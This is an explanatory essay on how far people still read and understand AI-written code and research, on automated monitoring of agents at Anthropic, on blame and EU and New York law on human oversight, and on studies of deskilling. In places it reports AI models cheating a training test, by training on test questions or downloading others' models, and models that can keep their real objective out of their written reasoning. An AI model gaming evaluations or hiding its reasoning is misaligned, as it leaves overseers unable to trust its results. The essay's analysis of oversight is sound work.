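According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If an engineer added eight times as much code but spent no more time reading it, each line would get an eighth of the reading time.

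Models also do some of the safety research. In one project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each attempt by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

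In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic proposed regular public figures on how much AI research is done by AI. It uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By the company's count, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) gives the February figure as less than 1% and reports that AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic has not recorded full autonomy in any area it measured.

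"Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the work. An engineer would count as supervising whether they read every line before approving it or only glanced at a summary. The 26% therefore measures delegation, and people could in principle delegate this much while reading and understanding as much as before.

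Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to estimate the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) lists some difficulties that Anthropic acknowledges, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

METR, an independent organization that studies AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that human researchers remain in control and use AI largely as a research assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Outsiders cannot easily check this finding, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic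 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

### How much people read

The best measurements of human review come from public code. In open-source projects, a second person usually reviews a programmer's proposed change before it enters the main version. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before AI agents left detectable traces in the code, with October 2025 to June 2026.

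By the end of the period, at least 17% of proposed changes carried traces of AI. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace. Regular contributors also submitted more code, with a median increase of 183%.

The table leaves out the accounts that submitted changes in bulk. The second and third rows follow from the published totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
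|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that a second person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Reviewers' comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Among changes without traces of AI, the share that a second person reviewed stayed almost the same. The share was lower for AI-assisted changes, but this difference disappears when the researchers give more weight to projects with more regular contributors, so it may reflect which projects use AI most.

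Comments per line clearly declined, falling by more than half. For changes without traces of AI, this was mostly because the changes became 65% longer, though reviewers also wrote about a quarter fewer comments per change. Reviewers commented about as often on AI-assisted changes as on others, but the AI-assisted changes had more lines to review.

Bodkin and colleagues call this suggestive of reduced attention, and the evidence supports little more than that. A reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave no comments. Programmers may also now use AI to fix small faults before a colleague sees them. The line counts include automatically generated files, which people never read closely. Code changes with and without traces of AI show similar declines, either because much AI use leaves no trace or because something else changed as well.

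The researchers separately analysed 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. They selected these accounts by volume alone and did not check for AI use. A second person reviewed about half of the accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Among projects that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%, so much of the apparent drop came from a change in which projects the accounts worked on.

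Review inside an AI company may look quite different. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code before it goes in. Anthropic also monitors its AI agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000 that month. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

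People thus read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. If the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, as Business Today reports, people read about one in every one or two million overall. This does not show that people read less than they used to, because nobody ever read agents' work on this scale. Oversight could still be adequate if those 50 transcripts are the ones that matter. To check whether they are, the company would need people to read a random sample of the transcripts that the system did not escalate.

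These figures cover agents doing everyday work. They don't measure how much of a new model's safety assessment is done by other models, or how many of the resulting transcripts a person reads before release.

Some staff say they read less code. In a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues quote, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, says that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another copy's output. Roon says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described a series of steps in AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, where reviews are automatic and people step in only for exceptions.

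### How well people understand the work

The fact that people read less is weak evidence that they don't understand enough. A senior engineer who directs a team can understand its work without reading every line of code, by knowing the design and asking good questions.

Selsam also makes a stronger claim, that people who do research with models are less and less able, or willing, to take "true ownership" of it. He can speak for his own habits, but this is a judgement about his colleagues, in a statement written to warn about risk. Anthropic quotes an anonymous employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". On days when everything works, the same person feels that nothing they do matters. These are first-hand reports, but nobody knows how common such experiences are among the companies' staff.

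Another Anthropic employee describes a loss of collaboration. Colleagues used to ask one another for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, and each favour created some "mutual awareness". Now they can ask Claude, which is faster and leaves them owing nothing in return. The employee did not go this far, but if engineers learn less about each other's work as a result, fewer people will be able to explain a system when its author is away.

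The companies' own figures can't settle whether the tools displace human judgement. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, and treats this as a sign that Claude's code works. Bodkin and colleagues object that this rate does not distinguish people who understand the code from people who only look at what it produces and try again. An engineer who has stopped reading the code will also make fewer corrections. Anthropic's success rate for coding sessions has a similar weakness. A session counts as successful if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did the task without needing correction, so a session with a fault that neither the engineer nor the judge noticed could count as a success.

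Bodkin and colleagues found no AI company that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what the agents produce. They propose that independent auditors test this understanding directly by questioning the people responsible for a piece of work.

### Whether more errors get through

Errors also got through when people did more of the checking. Anthropic applied its automated reviewer to past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. It would have missed the other two-thirds. An automated check can therefore add protection, as the second reading did in the Swedish screening trial, provided that people do not review less because of it.

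People who receive only a result or a summary will miss some kinds of error. The Information reported in 2026 on a test in which AI models had to improve four smaller models at tasks such as mathematics and coding. Some of the AI models cheated by training the smaller model on the questions it would later face, or by downloading a model that somebody else had trained. A manager who saw only the final score would have taken this for progress. The researchers who ran the test noticed the cheating, so the case shows only what a careless reader could miss. The article also reports that Dylan Scandinaro, OpenAI's head of preparedness, described the use of AI models to summarize the results of earlier experiments.

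Companies also use models to judge the work of other models, and the judge may favour answers like its own. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, and had Claude models suggest a next step from the same point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. It preferred the best model's idea 64% of the time. Anthropic warns that this was not a like-for-like comparison, because it chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement. If the judge was also biased towards answers like its own, the true figure is lower. To check for this bias, people would have to grade a sample of the answers themselves.

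Outside reviewers have also caught a weak safety argument by reading it closely. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The reviewers criticized the sample size and the wording of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

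## Experiments on blame and the law on who must answer

The fourth step of the critics' argument is that explanation tools make it less clear who must answer for the errors that get through when people check less. Experiments give this claim only weak support, and observers often blame the people involved more than the machine. The law puts most duties on companies, but the European Union has postponed some of the main ones, and employers in New York City have found a similar duty easy to avoid.

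### Who feels responsible

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tested how explanations affect the responsibility that people assign to an AI system. In March 2025, they asked 200 online participants whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI model's answer and could then change their own. One group of 102 also saw SHAP scores for a few facts about the car, while the other 98 saw only the model's answer. The original model was right 98% of the time, so the researchers tampered with its inputs until it was right only half the time. Participants got no feedback on how well they were doing.

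The researchers counted how often participants switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one (a harmful switch) and from a wrong answer to the model's right one (a helpful switch). Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how clearly the AI had shown its reasoning, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

People who saw explanations rated the AI's reasoning as somewhat clearer. The researchers then estimated how this clarity rating was related to harmful switches, both directly and through the other two ratings.

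| Route from clarity to harmful switches | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Net | | +0.173 |

In the second row, 0.796 measures how closely clarity was associated with trust, and 0.265 measures how closely trust was associated with harmful switches. The third row works the same way.

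Overall, people who found the AI's reasoning clearer tended to make more harmful switches, in which they gave up a right answer. They usually also trusted the AI more and held it more responsible, and people with those attitudes made more harmful switches. But among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches, which is the benefit that designers of explanations hope for.

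Clarity was also associated with more helpful switches, by almost the same amount (0.174), though the researchers could not trace this to any single route. They suggest that explanations may persuade people more than they help them correct mistakes. The totals also fit a simpler reading, that people who found the AI clear followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

These results do not prove that the SHAP scores made people shift responsibility to the AI. The researchers controlled who saw the scores, but they measured how clear each person found the AI without controlling it. With 200 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, and seeing the scores correlated at only 0.10 with assigning responsibility to the AI, 0.10 with trust and 0.11 with harmful switches. The last is about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over twelve cars, which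 could easily be due to chance. People inclined to trust machines may have given high ratings on every scale. Because the questionnaire came last, some people who had followed the AI may have called it responsible to excuse themselves.

The responsibility ratings are also hard to interpret. One statement described the outcome as "the responsibility (contribution) of the AI", so a participant could agree only because the AI had influenced the answer. The stakes were also low, and a loan officer who expects to defend her decision to a manager may feel differently about who is responsible for it.

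### Whom observers blame

Other people will decide whether to blame the officer, whatever she feels. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that human operators can similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

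One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged the situation, cut back the emergency cooling and received much of the blame. They had relied on something like an unfaithful explanation, a plausible signal that did not match what the valve had done.

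The loan officer at the bank is closest to the decision. If she has a few minutes for each file and a panel showing reasons that look sensible, she has the authority to reject the model's advice but is unlikely to know when she should. The panel could even make her position worse, because a manager can point out that the reasons were on her screen. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argued in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations may make patients and other affected people seem to have more control than they do, and that designers could use those people, or the algorithm itself, as scapegoats.

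In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, members of the same team, ran three studies with 1,153 people on reactions to harm caused by AI systems. Whether the system could explain itself made no detectable difference to how much participants blamed the system, its designers or its users. This is evidence against the fears that explanations draw blame away from people or add to the blame on users. But participants in such studies react to brief descriptions of a case, whereas a court would hear evidence about what was on the officer's screen and how long she had to read it.

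Experiments on AI without explanations give more support to Elish's idea. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car, and found that people blamed the driver more than the machine when both had made mistakes. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. A professional who overrules a machine that turns out to be right therefore risks extra blame, which is the incentive behind the interpreter's trap.

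### What EU law requires of human oversight

Accountability differs from blame. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) breaks accountability into three powers held by a forum, such as a court or a regulator: to demand information from whoever acted, to discuss it with them, and to impose a sanction. Kun finds all three in Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that allowed English barons to bring a grievance to the king and to use force if he did not put it right. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, however much the forum knows.

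Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that an overseer can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the article. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

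These duties fall on companies. The organization that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A loan officer who approves a wrong output does not breach Article 14, so the Act gives her some protection from becoming a crumple zone, but her employer can still discipline her for the mistake. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, because a provider might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual, and an officer who knows about the bias may still be subject to it.

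None of these oversight rules apply yet. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the rules were due to start. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit, recruitment and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The EU justified the delay by citing late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

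Systems already in use on those dates will generally be exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applies. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organizations once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures that support this knowledge, such as training or internal guidance.

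### What a refused applicant can demand

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, as agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. The right applies when a high-risk system is used and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A bank, for example, has to answer an applicant itself rather than send her to its supplier, although the supplier has to give the bank the information it needs.

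The delay does not appear to cover Article 86. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, applies the Act in general from 2 August 2026 and postpones three sections on high-risk systems. Article 86 is not in those sections, but they contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the supplier's duty to provide information. Until December 2027, a bank could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, or that it cannot explain what its supplier has not told it.

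The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains an older right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the firm might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

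That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, and Martens and colleagues warn that a firm could give one truthfully and still leave out the embarrassing facts. The requirement to describe what the firm actually applied is stricter, and a LIME chart might not meet it because it describes a simple stand-in for the model.

The Court also ruled that a firm that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's. In Kun's terms, a forum can then demand information that the applicant could not get alone. An earlier ruling, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, makes it harder for a bank and its supplier to blame each other, because calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

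An explanation can describe a model accurately and still give no lawful ground for the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, propose checking an agency's letters against the law. They had a language model translate the rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, into logical statements. Separate software then tests whether a letter's reason and outcome are consistent with those statements, and lists the rules in conflict if they are not. In one case, a county stopped payments to a one-person household because its income of $2,678.41 exceeded the $2,082 limit, and the software found this consistent with the rules.

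The researchers tested the system on explanations from 50 appeal cases and on the same explanations with the outcome reversed, so a letter might cite excessive income as the reason for approving someone. The system classified about 98% of these correctly. It was less reliable at naming the right rule, especially in cases about income. But few real letters are likely to contradict themselves so plainly, and the test does not show how often the system would find subtler faults.

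The system also doesn't check whether the stated reason is the real one, so a letter that cited a lawful reason to hide an unlawful one would pass. A reviewer needs evidence about what influenced the model's output to catch that. An applicant could need both the legal check and the technical check, because they find different faults.

### Audits and New York City's record

Auditors can look across decisions for patterns that no single applicant could see. Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law, will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. New York City has enforced a similar requirement since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

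The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a common US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. The auditor does not have to check whether the tool selects good employees, whether it is fair to older or disabled applicants, or whether its explanations are true.

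For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which under the city's rules covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can decide that it has nothing to report, and an outsider cannot tell whether the recruiters exercise judgement or merely approve the ranking. Giving a person the final say, even nominally, can therefore exempt a tool from the audit requirement.

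The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints works poorly here because rejected candidates may never learn that a tool was involved. Kun notes that an audit must first establish that there is an AI system to examine, which is not always clear.

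Illinois should have less trouble with this first stage, since there are few large developers and they are well known. The harder questions will be what auditors are allowed to see and what happens when they find a fault. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that a detailed audit can still leave the public with little to judge. If nobody acts on an auditor's findings, the audit provides information without the sanction that Kun considers essential.

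### Reviewing a model's reasoning instead of an official's

These laws treat AI mainly as a threat to accountability. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that it could eventually make government more accountable than it is now. US federal agencies have already reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which they classify as high-impact. The argument begins with a weakness of human officials:

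1. When a claims examiner refuses someone a disability benefit, a court can read her stated reasons but cannot check whether they are what moved her. Psychologists have found that people often misreport the causes of their own judgements, so she may not know either.
2. Courts therefore review procedure, asking whether an agency kept a record, answered objections and gave reasons. Experienced officials learn to write records that will survive this review, whatever their real reasoning was.
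3. Anyone with access to a model can record and examine its computation. If interpretability tools became reliable, a reviewer could see whether the model had really considered an objection or whether its stated reason was a pretext.
4. Courts could then review the reasoning itself and require less paperwork.

The paperwork is a burden. In one of Caputo's examples, a US agency took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard, after processing 700,000 public comments and writing a 200-page explanation. Caputo also suggests using interpretability tools to compare a benefits model before and after an update. If the new version gave more weight to medical evidence and less to work history, applicants would need to know, even if the approval rate stayed the same.

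Caputo calls this part of the argument speculative and acknowledges that current techniques give only limited insight into large models. In technical tests, tools that read a model's internals helped AI agents find some planted faults, but did not help them predict behaviour that nobody had planted. A bias in a benefits model would usually not have been planted.

Reviewers don't need better tools to give a model the same file a thousand times, changing only the applicant's postcode or age. Nobody can do this with a claims examiner, who would notice the repetition and remember her earlier answers. The experiment can show that a fact the agency had no right to consider changed the outcome, though it does not reveal how the model reasons. Caputo's comparison with human officials is strongest here, and it depends more on access to the model than on an explanation of its internals.

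In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to demand faithful explanations from machines even if people's stated reasons are unreliable too. In important matters, people can be cross-examined and have their claims checked against documents, while users often accept a model's written reasoning without any such check. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its real objective out of its written reasoning. Inspecting a model's internals raises none of the moral and legal objections that would apply to inspecting a person's thoughts.

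Better inspection would still not settle who must answer for a decision, because a court cannot punish a model. Caputo's more immediate proposal addresses this by having agencies keep a file on each AI system. The file would record the system's purpose, its test results, the known limits of its explanations, and the officials who own it and can authorize changes. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. The file would also have to identify political choices, such as how many wrongful refusals to tolerate, so that officials could not pass them off as technical matters.

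This could add another layer to the procedure that Caputo wants to reduce. Caputo answers that auditors can reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the system's complexity. Caputo accepts that the proposal will have failed if the cost grows just as fast.

### Liability for explanations known to be unreliable

Developers now know that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues think this knowledge could either reduce or increase developers' responsibility. A developer might argue in its defence that users had no reason to believe the explanation. AI services already display notices that their answers may contain mistakes. But a known risk is foreseeable, and a company that can foresee a harm has a stronger duty to warn people and try to prevent it. Barez and colleagues favour the second view. They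 think developers should tell users about the problem and work on models whose reasoning is more faithful, and that warnings benefit users on the whole. They leave open how liability should depend on the details, such as whether an explanation actually misled someone.

The effect of a warning depends largely on how specific it is. Suppose every panel at the bank carries the line "This explanation may be inaccurate". The loan officer cannot tell which panels to doubt, and after a wrong refusal the supplier can say it warned the bank, and the bank can say it warned her. A general notice like this could shift more of the blame onto the loan officer, who has the least control. A specific warning, such as "This panel often omits the main factor when an applicant is self-employed", would give her a reason to check the payslips in those cases. It would also let a court determine whether the supplier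 knew about that fault and when it told the bank.

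## Evidence on motivation, skill and imagination

Critics fear that people who rely on explanation tools will eventually lose the skill, desire and imagination to investigate for themselves. Little of the evidence concerns explanation tools directly, and most comes from short experiments with chatbots that write code, solve problems or draft essays. In those experiments, people who let AI do the work tended to learn less, and some gave up sooner on the next task. People who asked the AI questions usually learned about as much as people who worked without AI.

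### Learning a new skill

Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who lost a skill they once had, a beginner who works with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write the complete solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

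Programmers with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was statistically significant (0.74 standard deviations) and widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check AI-written code. The chatbot didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one error for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned by fixing those errors.

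They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the chatbot users by what they did.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
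| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the last three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked more questions. People who took the slower route of typing out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

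These results apply fairly well to a junior researcher who learns about a model by sending an interpretability agent to study it. They hardly apply to the loan officer, because the panel of reasons doesn't assess applications for her. They also only partly support the critics, since the people who asked the chatbot for explanations were among those who learned most.

In another randomized experiment, AI improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. AI users spent less time writing and more time reading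 and searching, which may explain why the result differs from the one for programmers. Writing code gave the programmers practice in using Trio, but polishing an essay may teach students less about its topic than spending that time reading.

### Understanding work done with AI

An auditor has to find faults in work that an AI produced under her direction. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied a similar task in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and, without having warned participants, asked them to find the errors without help.

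| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

With AI, participants wrote a short program ten minutes faster but took half a minute longer to search it for errors. They also missed 20% of the errors, compared with 11.5% without AI, even though all the programs had passed the researchers' tests before the errors were added. Participants who copied most of the AI's code, and pasted the task description into their prompts instead of writing their own, understood the resulting program least.

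Participants ran about the same number of checks on both programs, so they did not use the time they saved to test more. More than half (18 of 33) also rated their understanding of the two programs as equal. Memory explains part of the gap. Participants said they recognized 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. An auditor who only reads an agent's report has no such memory.

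The gap may be wider for agents, which leave people less to do than chatbots do. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. An interpretability agent is more like the coding agent than the chatbot.

Like some staff at AI companies, software developers describe this problem at work. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and discussions about code that nobody on a team fully understands. According to these accounts, the gap can go unnoticed while the software works, until somebody has to change or explain it. The reviewers collected opinions and experiences, so they can't say how common the problem is. They also point out that one person's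 ignorance does no harm if a colleague understands the code.

### Losing a skill that people already have

Almost all of these experiments test whether people learn something new. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) is a rare study of experienced professionals. It took place at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The study covers only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

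This is close to what the critics predict. The markings direct the doctor's eye, as do the heat maps that some explanation tools draw on X-rays, but the system was detecting growths, not explaining a prediction. The study also had no comparison clinics, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have caused some of the drop.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data that companies and researchers collect on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and seldom show whether newcomers are acquiring them. The skills of senior staff who learned without AI could therefore hide a shortfall among newcomers for years, as those of Bainbridge's first operators could. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

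### Persistence and enjoyment

Someone with the skill to check a model may still not bother. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments in which some people could use GPT-5 on a series of problems and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

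| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. This rule removed 26% of the people without AI and 3% of those with it. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took alone at the start. The difference in correct answers shrank to six percentage points but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

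The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. In the second experiment, they solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, almost the same as people who never had AI.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. But they tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months. Participants also had nothing at stake when they skipped a fraction problem, so their behaviour is weak evidence about an auditor whose job is to find faults. The experiments are most relevant to an auditor who has grown used to an agent's conclusions and then has to test one herself.

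Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four experiments with 3,562 people on office tasks such as writing a performance review. People who had worked with AI and then did a different task alone reported, on average, 11% less intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) and 20% more boredom. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) compares about 200 people's ratings of their own creative work with and without AI. Their intrinsic motivation averaged 4.08 with AI and 4.93 without, a medium-sized difference. Their interest in outside rewards fell less than half as much, perhaps because AI takes over more of the process than of the result.

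Much of the pleasure of creative work comes from making things. Labelling thousands of neurons in a network may offer less of that pleasure, and a researcher might be glad to hand the job over. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers reported high enjoyment with or without AI, and in Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students found learning more enjoyable with AI than without it.

For some people, less practice and less confidence may reinforce each other. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), an interview study of programming students, one student thought they would learn more without AI but expected to "probably fail". Many of the other students enjoyed programming less when AI removed the struggle.

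How people divide the work with AI also affects their satisfaction. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT the next. The researchers randomly assigned how each student would work with ChatGPT. Some could only approve or reject what the AI proposed, from the first idea to the final edit. Others supplied the idea and outline and left the drafting to the AI, and a third group worked with it throughout. The students who only approved or rejected proposals were the least satisfied, and they finished no sooner. Readers also found their stories less interesting than the ones those students had written alone.

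An auditor who signs off an interpretability agent's finished report is much like the students who only approved. She might find the work more satisfying if she chose the hypotheses herself and let the agent run the experiments. This is only a guess, because an audit, unlike a story, has a right answer.

### The essay-writing study

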